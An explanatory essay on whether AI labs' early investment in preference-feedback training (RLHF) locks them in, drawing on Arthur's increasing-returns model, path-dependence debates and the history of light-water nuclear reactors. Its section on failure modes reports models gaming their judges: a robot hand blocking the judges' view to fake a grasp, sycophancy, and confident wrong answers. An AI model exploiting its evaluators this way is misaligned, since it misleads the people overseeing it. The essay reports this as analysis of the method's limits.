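# Does early investment in preference-feedback training make AI labs slow to change methods?

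## Preference-feedback training and the claim that it locks labs in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare several answers the model has given to the same request and mark the ones they prefer, and the developer then adjusts the model to give more answers like those. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in early 2022 and later for ChatGPT, and Anthropic, Google and Meta used it for their own assistants. In some versions of the method, another AI model does the comparing. The broader term "preference-feedback training" means training a model to produce outputs that human or AI judges prefer.

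The labs that train the largest models have since built software, hired staff and signed data contracts around this method. Meanwhile, many researchers have argued that it will break down on systems more capable than the people judging them. If it does, labs may be slow to replace it because they have invested so much in it. Whether they would be is largely a question of economics and psychology, but answering it requires knowing what the training involves and how it might fail.

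### The InstructGPT procedure

Developers first train a language model to predict text using a huge body of writing. After this stage, called pretraining, the model continues whatever text it receives. In *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. A model fresh from pretraining named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model with further training answered the question, added the dates of Bush's two terms, and stopped.

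In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the three-step method that became standard for this further training. They started from the company's model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test.

1. Demonstrations. Contractors wrote their own answers to prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
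2. Comparisons and a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so a single ranking yielded many comparisons. The team used the pairs to train a reward model, a second and smaller language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number.
3. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. No person had to judge anything at this stage.

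A developer can repeat the comparisons and the reinforcement learning as the model improves, collecting fresh comparisons on its latest answers.

The link between human choices and the reward model's numbers is a short formula. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

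If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a judge will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 2 would give 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made by reducing a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. Only the difference between scores affects the prediction, so adding five points to every score changes nothing.

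Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model learned from a noisy signal. Comparisons also don't record how strongly a judge prefers one answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which type A answers are always worth 1 to a judge. Type B answers are worth 10, but the judge notices their value only 40% of the time and otherwise counts them as 0. The judge picks A in 60% of comparisons, although even the judge's own flawed ratings average 4 for B and 1 for A.

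Since the reward model is only an approximation of what people want, a model that chases its score hard enough will find answers that score well and read badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score. For an answer y to a prompt x, the model in training maximises

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the model gave it after the demonstrations alone, and β sets how much drift the developer will tolerate.

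The results explain the method's quick spread. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The method also took little computation. The final training run of the large InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. In 2022, then, a lab had put little computing into preference feedback relative to its other expenses, so any strong attachment to the method would have had to come from something other than the cost of training.

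### Three ways the method can fail on more capable systems

Human judges may be unable to evaluate a model's work. Casper and colleagues report that in one experiment, people checking a model's summaries of passages missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. In another, people overlooked security holes in code that an AI assistant had helped to write. A reward model trained on such judgments learns the judges' errors along with their preferences, and the problem should get worse as the work gets harder.

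The feedback may not cover the setting in which the model ends up working. InstructGPT showed a mild form of this problem. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its training data had too few prompts with false premises. However, the model also followed some instructions involving languages and computer code that its training data barely contained, so coverage need not be complete. The problem is much greater for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that RLHF assumes feedback on a representative sample of a system's behaviour, and that no person can supervise such a sample of what an agent does over thousands of steps.

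A model can also learn to exploit its judge. In one case that Casper and colleagues describe, developers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using judges who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the judges' viewpoint and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. Language models do a milder version of this when they tell people what they want to hear, known as sycophancy, or sound confident when wrong. Exploitation differs from simple error by the judge because the score rewards approval even where it diverges from quality, so training steers the model toward behavior that the judge wrongly approves. Casper and colleagues also cite evidence from a suite of test environments that such gaming becomes more likely as a model's abilities increase.

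These faults call for different repairs. A lab whose feedback has poor coverage might sensibly buy more of the same kind. But more feedback does little when the judges cannot tell good work from bad, and it may do harm if the model has learned to fool them. So a lab that responds to a failure by collecting more preference data may be stuck, or it may be making the right repair, depending on the fault.

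The 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues remains the most useful catalogue of the early objections because it sorts them into tractable and fundamental problems. It defines a problem as fundamental if fully solving it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, whether or not such a method exists yet. Tired or careless judges count as a tractable problem. The fundamental problems include judges who cannot evaluate difficult tasks, judges whom a model can mislead, reward models that generalise badly from correct labels, and models that behave badly in new settings despite correct rewards. The survey recommends either avoiding these problems by not using RLHF or compensating for them with other safety measures, and most of its specific recommendations are of the second kind.

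The labs already knew about these shortcomings. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in the InstructGPT paper that their approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but called RLHF a building block for several proposals that would. Casper and colleagues wrote that many of the shortcomings were already "known to research and product teams", and Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper that popularised the method, described it as a "basic solution" on the way to harder work. Ignorance of the shortcomings is therefore a poor explanation of why labs kept using RLHF, though they could have known that the method had limits without knowing whether they had reached them.

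### The lock-in claim

The claim is that labs that have organised themselves around preference feedback will keep relying on it even when a better method would be worth the effort of switching. This mixes several ideas that an everyday example can separate.

A family pays 8,000 dollars for an oil boiler. Three years later, a heat pump would cost 5,000 dollars to buy and install, and the used boiler has no resale value. The 8,000 dollars is a sunk cost, which a rational decision ignores because the family can't recover it. The 5,000 dollars is a switching cost, which a rational decision must count because the family hasn't spent it yet. If the heat pump would save 3,000 dollars over the years the family expects to stay, it makes sense for them to keep the boiler. If it would save 9,000 dollars and they still keep the boiler, they are locked in, meaning that an early choice persists even though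 a better option is available and worth its cost. They may be keeping it because they hate to waste the original 8,000 dollars. If they also pay for a new burner to prove that the boiler was a good buy, that is escalation of commitment.

Path dependence is a weaker notion than any of these. Suppose the family chose oil only because no local firm fitted heat pumps that winter, and would have bought a pump if one had opened a year sooner. The order of events shaped the outcome, but keeping the boiler now isn't necessarily a mistake. A neighbour who sees only the boiler can't tell which of these explanations is right, and an outsider who sees only that a lab still uses RLHF in some form has much the same problem.

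Writers on technology have long held that early choices can persist for reasons unrelated to merit. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies this idea to AI, listing coordination effects, sunk costs and organisational routines among the sources of lock-in. It includes alignment procedures (methods for making models behave as intended) among the early choices with lasting effects. This is a reason to look for lock-in, but not a measurement of it. The claim that preference feedback in particular causes lock-in rests on three supposed mechanisms, and the best statements of each come from arguments about something else.

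Infrastructure is the most tangible source of lock-in. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind argue that investment at the scale of the leading labs requires commitments that are "costly to modify", and that leaving the current approach "risks stranding these assets". *Making Intelligence* (2022) draws on the computer scientist Sara Hooker's observation that research ideas sometimes win because they suit the available software and hardware. However, the DeepMind argument concerns deep learning as a whole, where the assets are mostly chips and data centres. A lab that gave up reward models would still use the same chips. For preference feedback, the infrastructure at risk is only the software that trains and serves reward models, the tools people use to compare answers, and the contracts that supply those people.

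The DeepMind researchers expect staff trained in the current approach to produce most of their new ideas within it, which widens its lead over rival approaches. Something similar could happen with preference feedback. Even the small InstructGPT project had an onboarding process for contractors, detailed written instructions, and a chat room where researchers answered questions about hard cases. It is plausible that people who become good at running such an operation will tend to see the next problem as one that better comparisons could solve, but confirming this would take evidence from inside the labs.

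The fullest discussion of the third channel, organisational commitment, is in Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay on model specs, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. It gives four reasons why a company might resist rewriting its spec: the many teams that agreed to the old version would have to agree again; the training process has adapted to it; billions of conversations have exposed its faults, while a new version's faults would be unknown; and the people who wrote it are proud of it. When these reasons are applied to training methods, only pride is an attachment to the past. A lab that switched methods would still have to renew agreement, rebuild processes and deal with unknown faults, so it may be reasonable to hesitate for those reasons.

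Labs may keep using preference-feedback training for reasons that would apply even to a lab with no past investment in it. *Position* (2026) attributes the adoption of preference-based training to commercial pressure for assistants that respond to what users expect, and observes that labs then treat the resulting sycophancy as a defect to fix. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also calls RLHF commercially valuable, while accepting that it does not scale to sufficiently superhuman systems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert considers this style of training difficult to replace because preference data is such a rich source.

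### Four levels at which a lab could be stuck

"Stuck on RLHF" can mean quite different things, and a lab may be free in one respect and stuck in another.

| What the lab holds on to | What letting go would look like |
|---|---|
| One algorithm, such as PPO | Using another that learns from the same comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model |
| Human preferences as the signal | Using verifiable rewards: scores from an automatic check, such as a passed software test |
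| Reward-driven training in general | Using document training: further training on synthetic texts that describe how the model should think and behave |
| The belief that this work is the road to alignment | Moving researchers and plans to other approaches, such as scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise work they cannot judge unaided |

AI judges don't fit neatly into the table. A lab that replaces its contractors with an AI judge no longer pays for human comparisons, but it still trains on preferences. Casper and colleagues also point out that such a judge learned from human text and follows human-written instructions.

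The distinctions matter because evidence that labs have changed their algorithms does not show that they have changed their beliefs. Published recipes have changed a good deal since 2022, and Lambert's lecture describes RLHF as now one tool among several. This is evidence against attachment to PPO, but it does not settle whether a lab's safety plans still assume that better feedback will be enough. The critical essay *What just happened?* is closer to that second concern. It argues that proposals for scalable oversight immediately diverged from the RLHF engineering their proposers took up.

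### What would count as evidence of lock-in

Early investment in preference-feedback training locked a lab in only if a better alternative was available at the time, the lab took longer to adopt it than switching costs justify, and the early investment caused that delay.

"Better" has to include usefulness and cost as well as safety, since the same training makes the product worth paying for. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a technique that makes models much less capable might not be adopted at all. Whether a better method was "available" is harder to judge. The DeepMind researchers knew of no mature rival to the current approach to AI, and a defender of the labs could say something similar about preference feedback. But *Should attention be all we need?* (2022), which is about machine-learning research generally, argues that researchers can find out whether an alternative is more effective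 only by investing a similar amount of time and energy in it, and that each decision to continue with the familiar method makes the next such decision easier. On that view, the early choice could itself have caused the lack of a rival. This is a fair point about the research field over a decade, but it doesn't show that a particular lab ignored a better method in a particular year if that method did not yet exist.

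Judging whether a lab's delay is unreasonable requires an estimate of how long a careful switch takes. If a lab needs a year to test a new method on everything its assistant does, waiting a year is not a sign of irrationality, no matter how bad the old method looks to outsiders.

Most casual versions of the claim fail to show that early investment causes labs to keep their methods. A lab can keep an old method because customers like the results or because its managers doubt the new one, regardless of what it spent in 2022. The cleanest test would compare labs that invested early and heavily with labs that did not, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as a technique that all the leading labs use, which leaves few to compare. The closest comparison is a newly founded lab with no annotation contracts or reward-model code of its own. If it also chooses preference feedback, its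 own past spending can't be the reason, though it may still be drawing on software and trained people that other labs' spending produced.

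## Economic models of how an early choice persists

Economists have a standard account of how an early choice can persist without anyone making a mistake. The best-known version is W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), and his earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the model in detail. Arthur observes that many technologies improve as more people use them, so whichever one gets ahead early can attract even people who would otherwise have preferred its rival. The same could happen to training methods if each lab that trains on preference feedback makes the method a little better for the next lab.

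### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job, and nobody owns either. Many adopters arrive one at a time, and each must choose a technology on arrival and keep it for good. The payoff depends on how many people chose that technology earlier, and later adoptions don't change it. Half the adopters are of type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are of type S, who naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order. The randomness represents what Arthur calls "small events", circumstances too minor for an observer to know about, such as whose old machine wears out first.

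| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen technologies A and B, and r and s, both positive, are the gains per earlier adopter. The other terms are base payoffs, with a_R larger than b_R and b_S larger than a_S.

A type S adopter goes against their natural preference and picks A when

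a_S + s·n_A > b_S + s·n_B, which rearranges to n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s.

The critical lead is therefore the strength of the natural preference divided by the gain per earlier adopter, and it does not depend on the total number of adopters. By the same steps, type R adopters abandon A once B leads by more than (a_R − b_R) / r.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a simple numerical version. Each adopter gets a base payoff of 10 from the technology they naturally prefer and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the technology they choose. A lead of 20 adopters (2 / 0.1) therefore offsets the natural preference. Suppose 80 people have chosen A and 60 have chosen B. A type S adopter, who naturally prefers B, would get 8 + 8 = 16 from A and 10 + 6 = 16 from B, and is indifferent. If one more person has chosen A, it gives 16.1 and the type S adopter chooses it. Type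 R adopters already prefer A, so everyone chooses A from then on, and each new adopter adds another 0.1 to its advantage. A subsidy of 0.2 for B would change a type S adopter's choice at a lead of 21, but the subsidy would have to exceed 8 at a lead of 100.

One technology must eventually win. While the lead is 20 or less in either direction, each type R arrival raises it by one and each type S arrival lowers it by one. From any such position, 21 arrivals in a row of the type that prefers the leading technology are enough to settle the contest. The chance that the next 21 arrivals are all of that type is only about one in two million, but such a run is certain to come in an endless queue. Most contests end much sooner, because the lead can also reach the limit gradually. If indifferent adopters keep to their natural preference, the average contest takes 441 adopters, the square of 21. Each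 technology has an even chance at the start, but an early run of luck that puts A ahead by 10 raises its chance of winning to 74%.

This result depends on rising returns. If earlier adoption made no difference, each type of adopter would choose the technology it preferred, and the shares would settle near one half. If popularity made a technology more expensive, adopters would move away from whichever was ahead, and both would survive.

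In this example neither technology is better for everyone, so it is hard to say that the market has gone wrong. In Arthur's second example, the market settles on the technology with the lower total payoff. All adopters are alike. A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten earlier adopters. B's payoff starts at only 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. The first adopter picks A, and so does everyone after, because B's payoff stays at 4 while it has no users. Yet for the same number of earlier adopters, B has the higher payoff once that number exceeds 30. If 100 people all adopted the same technology, their payoffs would total 1,450 with A and 1,750 with B. Each adopter made the best available choice, and none had a reason to accept a lower payoff from B to benefit later adopters.

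### Three degrees of path dependence

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis are the main critics of this literature. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), they argue that the literature uses "path dependence" for three different situations, and that evidence for the harmless ones then makes the harmful one seem more credible. These three situations, which they call degrees of path dependence, are easy to apply to AI labs.

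- **First degree.** An early choice persists and would cost something to undo, but it does no harm. A lab picks one of two equally good tools for collecting comparisons and still uses it four years later.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. A lab builds its training around reward models, and a method that nobody had tested then later proves better.
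- **Third degree.** A better alternative is, or was, known, feasible and worth its full cost, and the lab does not take it.

Only third-degree path dependence is a remediable error. First-degree path dependence leaves nothing to remedy, and in a second-degree case the lab could not have chosen the better path on purpose because it was visible only in hindsight. If the lab later learns of the better method and switching is worthwhile, staying with the old one becomes a third-degree error from then on. The claim that preference feedback locks labs in is therefore a claim of third-degree path dependence.

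The test includes every cost of changing course, even the cost of getting people to agree. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore class it as only a first-degree case when a firm, like the family with the boiler, keeps old equipment because replacing it would cost more than it would save.

They also doubt that third-degree cases are common, because someone who knows that B is better can profit from that knowledge. An owner of B could sell it below cost to the first users and recover the loss from later ones. In Arthur's second example, this owner could afford to outbid an owner of A. The error persists only if someone who knows that B is better fails to profit from it and adopters consider only their own immediate payoff.

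The defenders of path dependence have two good replies. The first is that the interesting cases involve poor foresight, so the knowledgeable investor does not exist. Puffert makes this point about the cases that economic historians usually cite, and notes that lock-in as Arthur and Paul David use the term means a stable outcome, which may well be impossible to remedy. The second is Arthur's finding that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in. Suppose payoffs in his second example depended on the final number of users. If 99 others are going to choose A, one more person would get 4 from choosing B and 19 from choosing A. Everyone choosing A is therefore a stable outcome even when everyone knows that B would be better for the group, and escaping it takes coordination.

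The earlier worry that a rival method may be poor only because nobody invested in it does not fit well into the three degrees. Liebowitz and Margolis call this "hypothetical path dependence" and consider it impossible to prove or refute, since nobody can know what the missing research would have found. It is still a serious possibility for AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that as long as the current way of building AI keeps delivering progress, there will be less incentive to invest in research on alternatives. The same reasoning would apply to preference feedback while it keeps producing assistants that sell. But "impossible to prove" seems too strong, because researchers can try a neglected training method on a small model and see how quickly it improves. Such a trial can show whether the method deserves more money, though not what a decade of work on it would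 have produced.

### One lab deciding whether to switch

In Arthur's model, adopters act separately, and none of them gains from the help they give to later adopters. A single lab that bears the early losses of learning a new method also collects the later gains, so it avoids much of the coordination problem and is left to decide whether the investment is worthwhile.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each release trained with a lab's old method is worth 100 to the lab, counting revenue and anything else it values, including safety. With a new method, the first release is worth 80, the next three are worth 95, 110 and 125 as the staff learn to use it, and every later release is worth 140. Switching costs 60 for software, data and testing. The last three columns of the table show the lab's cumulative gain or loss from switching, compared with keeping the old method.

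| Release | Old method | New method | Total if switching were free | Total at a cost of 60 | Total at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | −20 | −80 | −30 |
| 2 | 100 | 95 | −25 | −85 | −35 |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | −15 | −75 | −25 |
| 4 | 100 | 125 | +10 | −50 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 140 | +50 | −10 | +40 |
| 6 | 100 | 140 | +90 | +30 | +80 |

At a cost of 60, the switch pays off only from the sixth release. A lab whose managers or investors will judge it on the next two releases expects to be 85 behind by then if it switches, so it stays with the old method. This is not a sunk-cost error, because the table leaves out what the lab has already spent on the old method, and the answer would be the same whether that was 5 or 5,000. An outsider who knew only that the new method eventually yields 40% more might easily think the lab had made that error.

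If the lab can reuse most of its software and switching costs only 10, it breaks even at the fourth release and is ahead from the fifth. The lab judged on two releases still wouldn't switch, since it would be 35 behind. Cheaper switching lets a lab break even sooner, but the lab judged on two releases would keep the old method even if switching were free, because the new method starts out worse.

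Whether staying with the current method is a third-degree error depends on whose interests count. It is the right decision for managers whose jobs depend on the next two releases, but it forgoes an investment that would be profitable for owners who expect the lab to release models for years. This inefficiency comes from the managers' short horizon, so teaching them to ignore sunk costs would not fix it.

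*When to Switch to a New Technology* (1993) considers a closely related decision. A firm knows the cost of its current technique and must decide whether to switch to a new one that starts out more expensive and gets cheaper with experience. The firm does not know how quickly or how far the cost will fall. In the lab example, suppose there is an even chance that the new method's cost gets stuck at 95, and that the lab finds this out on the third release and then returns to the old method at no further cost. A failed attempt loses 90 in total: 60 for switching, 20 on the first release, and 5 on each of the next two. A lab that weighs the two outcomes equally must now count at least eight releases before switching looks worthwhile. Uncertainty about a new method can delay a switch as much as a high switching cost can.

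One legitimate reason past spending matters is that it leaves behind skill. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, modelled a producer who gets better at a technology by using it and loses part of that expertise when moving to a better one. A producer can become so skilled at the old technology that it never switches, while a less skilled rival keeps upgrading and eventually overtakes it. In an invented example, an expert gets 95 out of 100 from the old technology and a novice gets 60. The new technology has a maximum of 130, but at first the expert would get 94 from it and the novice 72. The expert would lose slightly by upgrading and the novice would gain, even though the expert would be better at both technologies.

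This comparison looks only at the current period. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, extended the model to firms that care about the future. They proved that such firms will accept a loss now for later gains, and that if firms are patient enough, the skilled firm never falls behind in this way. A lab that was early and good at preference feedback therefore has a reason to switch later than a newcomer, but that reason should be weaker the further ahead the lab plans.

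### How well the models fit AI labs

The field has few adopters. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major AI developers on disclosure, covers 13 companies. If 13 companies chose once each in the example with a critical lead of 20, lock-in would be impossible, since the last to choose could see a lead of at most 12. The simulations in Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar's *Competing Technologies* (2010) show how much Arthur's result depends on having many adopters choose in turn. The simulations started with a critical lead of 60, which rose to 120 when the gain per earlier adopter was halved. Lock-in then often failed to occur even among 10,000 adopters. This is consistent with the random-walk arithmetic, in which doubling the critical lead makes the average contest about four times as long.

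However, having few adopters weakens lock-in only if each one adds little to the method's value for later adopters. If a later adopter's natural preference is worth 2 and each earlier adopter adds 1.5, a lead of two adopters is worth 3, which is enough to override that preference. Something like this is plausible for AI in 2022, when one detailed paper on InstructGPT could save every other lab months of work. Thirteen companies could then converge on a method quickly, and the choice of the first two or three would matter a great deal.

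Publishing methods strengthens lock-in in the short run because one lab's experience with a method makes it more valuable to the next, which is the mechanism behind lock-in in Arthur's model. Publication also leaves the method without an owner, which makes the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis propose harder to arrange, since a lab that subsidised the early use of a better but freely available method would have no obvious way to recover the money. Over a longer period, however, publication can also help labs leave the old method, because it makes new alternatives easier to learn about.

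Labs may now be sharing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from harder questions and newly added companies, and the index covers much besides training methods. Still, if labs see less of one another's work, they have less reason to conform. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar tested a version of this by assuming that adopters cannot perceive a lead smaller than 5% of the market and follow their own preference when they perceive no lead. Lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. But secrecy also means that a lab that finds a better method will keep it from the others.

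Copying between rivals delays the first switch and speeds up the rest. Arthur assumed that adopters don't wait, but Liebowitz and Margolis point out that when later adopters do better, everyone would like to go last. In the lab example, suppose a rival switches now, and the lab waits two releases, copies what the rival has learned and starts at 110. Over eight releases, the rival gains 110 from switching and the lab gains 135, because it skips the two bad releases. If every lab expects another to go first, none switches, even though each would gain by switching alone. A strong first-mover advantage with customers would break this deadlock. Once one lab has switched and the results are visible, copying clearly weakens lock-in, because it removes both the early losses and the doubt about whether the method works.

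Shared software can strengthen or weaken lock-in. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies Hooker's point about available tools to software production, and argues that AI models, development tools, benchmarks and engineering skills now reinforce one another. Tools that work only for preference feedback strengthen lock-in because each improvement to them widens the gap that a new method must close. General tools weaken it by lowering the cost of switching, as in the example where that cost drops from 60 to 10.

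In simulations, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar let technology A capture two-thirds of a large market, then made rival technology B's basic appeal ten times greater and A's ten times smaller. The lock-in never broke. But in a version where the gain from earlier adoption belonged to the technology itself, halving A's gain sent adopters to B at once. With only a few labs, an established method is unlikely to have such an overwhelming advantage. Even so, a researcher who wants labs to adopt a new method may achieve more by making it run on the labs' existing tools than by making it a little better.

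Labs replace their models often, which weakens lock-in because they can choose again, unlike Arthur's adopters. Puffert observes that a choice that persists only because equipment is durable lasts no longer than the equipment. He also explains why some choices outlive all the equipment involved. Railways, for example, replace their track and trains at different times, so each new part has to fit the old ones. A lab that changes its training one stage at a time faces a mild version of this constraint, since new data must work with the existing reward model, and a new reward model must work with the existing data.

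Frequent releases also shorten the wait in calendar time. At four releases a year, the six in the example take eighteen months. But the same schedule may encourage managers to judge every release by itself, and if they do, the lab never accepts the first 80. Turnover helps a lab that can tolerate a disappointing model or can test the new method on a model it doesn't release.

Arthur's model fits labs worst in its assumption that adopting one technology rules out the other. A lab can train a model on human preferences and then on automatic checks, and it can change the mix from one release to the next. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further use eventually level off, and sharing is easier still when one product can use both. Being able to combine methods makes lock-in to a single training signal less likely, but it gives less protection to research on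 methods that are not yet ready to use, because a researcher who spends the year improving reward models is not working on scalable oversight.

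## Historical cases of firms and industries that kept or dropped an early technology

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use a type of reactor that American engineers first developed for submarines. In his 1990 article *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*, the economist Robin Cowan argued that this naval head start largely explains the reactor's dominance, and that other types might have suited power stations better. Critics of preference feedback similarly fear that labs will use a method developed for chat assistants to train systems it doesn't suit.

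### How a submarine engine came to dominate power stations

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases fast neutrons, which split further atoms more readily if a material called the moderator slows them down. A coolant carries the heat away to drive a turbine. The choice of moderator and coolant largely determines the reactor's design and fuel, as Soft Machines' blog series *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* explains. The shares in the table come from the World Nuclear Association's *Review of nuclear energy* (2026) and cover the 438 reactors operable in October 2025.

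| Type | Moderator | Coolant | Fuel | Share of reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | Over 84% |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | 11% |
| Gas-cooled | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural or lightly enriched uranium | 2% |

Ordinary water is cheap and cools well, but it absorbs neutrons, so a light water reactor needs enriched fuel and a fairly small core. Neither was a drawback in a submarine, because the United States already enriched uranium for weapons and a submarine has little room. *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (What is Nuclear) gives two reasons why the physicist Alvin Weinberg and his team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed water. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, which allows a very compact reactor, and naval engineers already knew and trusted water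 systems. The navy's first light water submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in 1955. The navy also built a submarine with a sodium-cooled reactor, the Seawolf, but that reactor proved less reliable.

President Eisenhower had promised civilian uses of nuclear technology in 1953, and adapting the submarine design was the quickest way to deliver one. The power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with essentially a naval reactor. It was far from economic, but it established its builder, Westinghouse, as a supplier of civilian plants. Its success also raised the profile of Milton Shaw, who had worked on it and who took charge of the US government's reactor development in 1964, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*

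In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate than the light water reactors that eventually did, according to John Lindberg's article on path dependence in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Britain had opened its gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956, and Canada was developing heavy water reactors, which need no enrichment plant. Operators could refuel both types without shutting them down, which helped countries that also wanted plutonium for weapons.

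The contest shifted toward light water reactors in the 1960s. In 1963 General Electric began selling complete light water plants at a fixed price, and Westinghouse soon followed. Both companies lost a lot of money on these plants (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016, *Innovation Pathway Study*). But the fixed prices persuaded electricity companies that the technology was mature, and they ordered dozens more plants without a price guarantee. By the time the first full-scale commercial plants started up at the end of the decade, American companies had ordered another 70 gigawatts, roughly 70 large reactors' worth, while knowing very little about what the plants would cost to build or how well they would run.

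Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a better technology to move a market off a worse one by selling below cost to the first users, but in this case the firms that sold below cost owned the technology that was already ahead.

Britain and France spent about 15 years trying to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the world's standard. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* dates the last sale of one to 1967, from France to Spain, and describes light water as completely dominant by the end of 1975, with only the Canadian design left as potential competition. Light water has kept its lead, and 55 of the 59 reactors that entered service in the decade to October 2025 were pressurised water reactors, the same broad type as the one in the Nautilus. Countries still occasionally try alternatives. World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists a 600-megawatt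 gas-cooled reactor that China began building in November 2026.

### The dispute over whether the rivals were better

Cowan's explanation, as Puffert summarises it, is that during the Cold War the political value of showing a peaceful use for nuclear technology outweighed the value of finding the most efficient reactor, and that engineers' experience with light water then made it the rational choice for each new plant. Cowan argued that there were fundamental scientific and engineering reasons to think another type might have been better given the same amount of development, though he did not claim to have shown this.

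Gas-cooled reactors can run at higher temperatures than light water reactors, so they turn more of their heat into electricity. Lindberg adds that light water reactors use fuel inefficiently and compare badly on waste. With their compact cores, they also risk a meltdown if the cooling water stops flowing, since the fuel can melt from its remaining heat even after the chain reaction has ended, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979.

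Gillespie and colleagues offer the main evidence on the other side. The US Atomic Energy Commission paid for experimental and demonstration reactors of many types, and light-water reactors proved the most economical and reliable. One rival, the Fermi fast reactor, never entered commercial operation because of continuing safety and technical problems. On this account, government engineers used results to narrow the options before electricity companies had to choose.

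The reactor types were not tested equally, though. In Gillespie and colleagues' lists of plants, the first light water reactors started up in 1953 and the first heavy water reactor in 1960. No gas-cooled reactor appears before 1967, four years after commercial orders for light water began. The programme therefore gave a fair idea of which type was best developed, which Cowan would not dispute, but it could not show how gas cooling would have developed with equal spending.

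Britain came closer to a full-scale trial of gas cooling, and it went badly. In 1965 the government chose its own Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor over American light water designs. The first station, Dungeness B, was due in 1970. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) reports that it took until 1983 and cost more than twice as much as planned after adjusting for inflation, and that Britain never exported a reactor of this type. Atomic Insights' *Water vs. Gas Cooled Reactors* describes a disadvantage of the earlier British design that had little to do with management. Gas carries heat away less well than water, so those reactors had to be several times larger than a water reactor of the same output, with huge pressure vessels and precisely built graphite structures.

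Even this trial is hard to interpret, because light water reactors might have gone badly in Britain too. In 1977 the economist David Henderson made an influential estimate of what Britain had lost by choosing gas-cooled reactors. Soft Machines calculates that his assumptions imply a cost of about £800 million for Sizewell B, the light water station that Britain later built. It actually cost £2 billion in the same prices.

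The British decision also looks like lock-in, in this case to a technology that lost. The Atomic Energy Authority had designed the gas-cooled reactor, employed over 41,000 people in the early 1960s, and helped assess the competing bids. Alec Cairncross, the head of the Government Economic Service, suspected that the assessment was biased, but Treasury officials felt they lacked the technical expertise to challenge it. Kelsey adds that engineers inside the Ministry of Power worried that the pressure vessel design was unfinished, but their concern never reached the Treasury. An AI lab would have the same problem if the team that runs its preference training were also the only team able to judge a proposed replacement.

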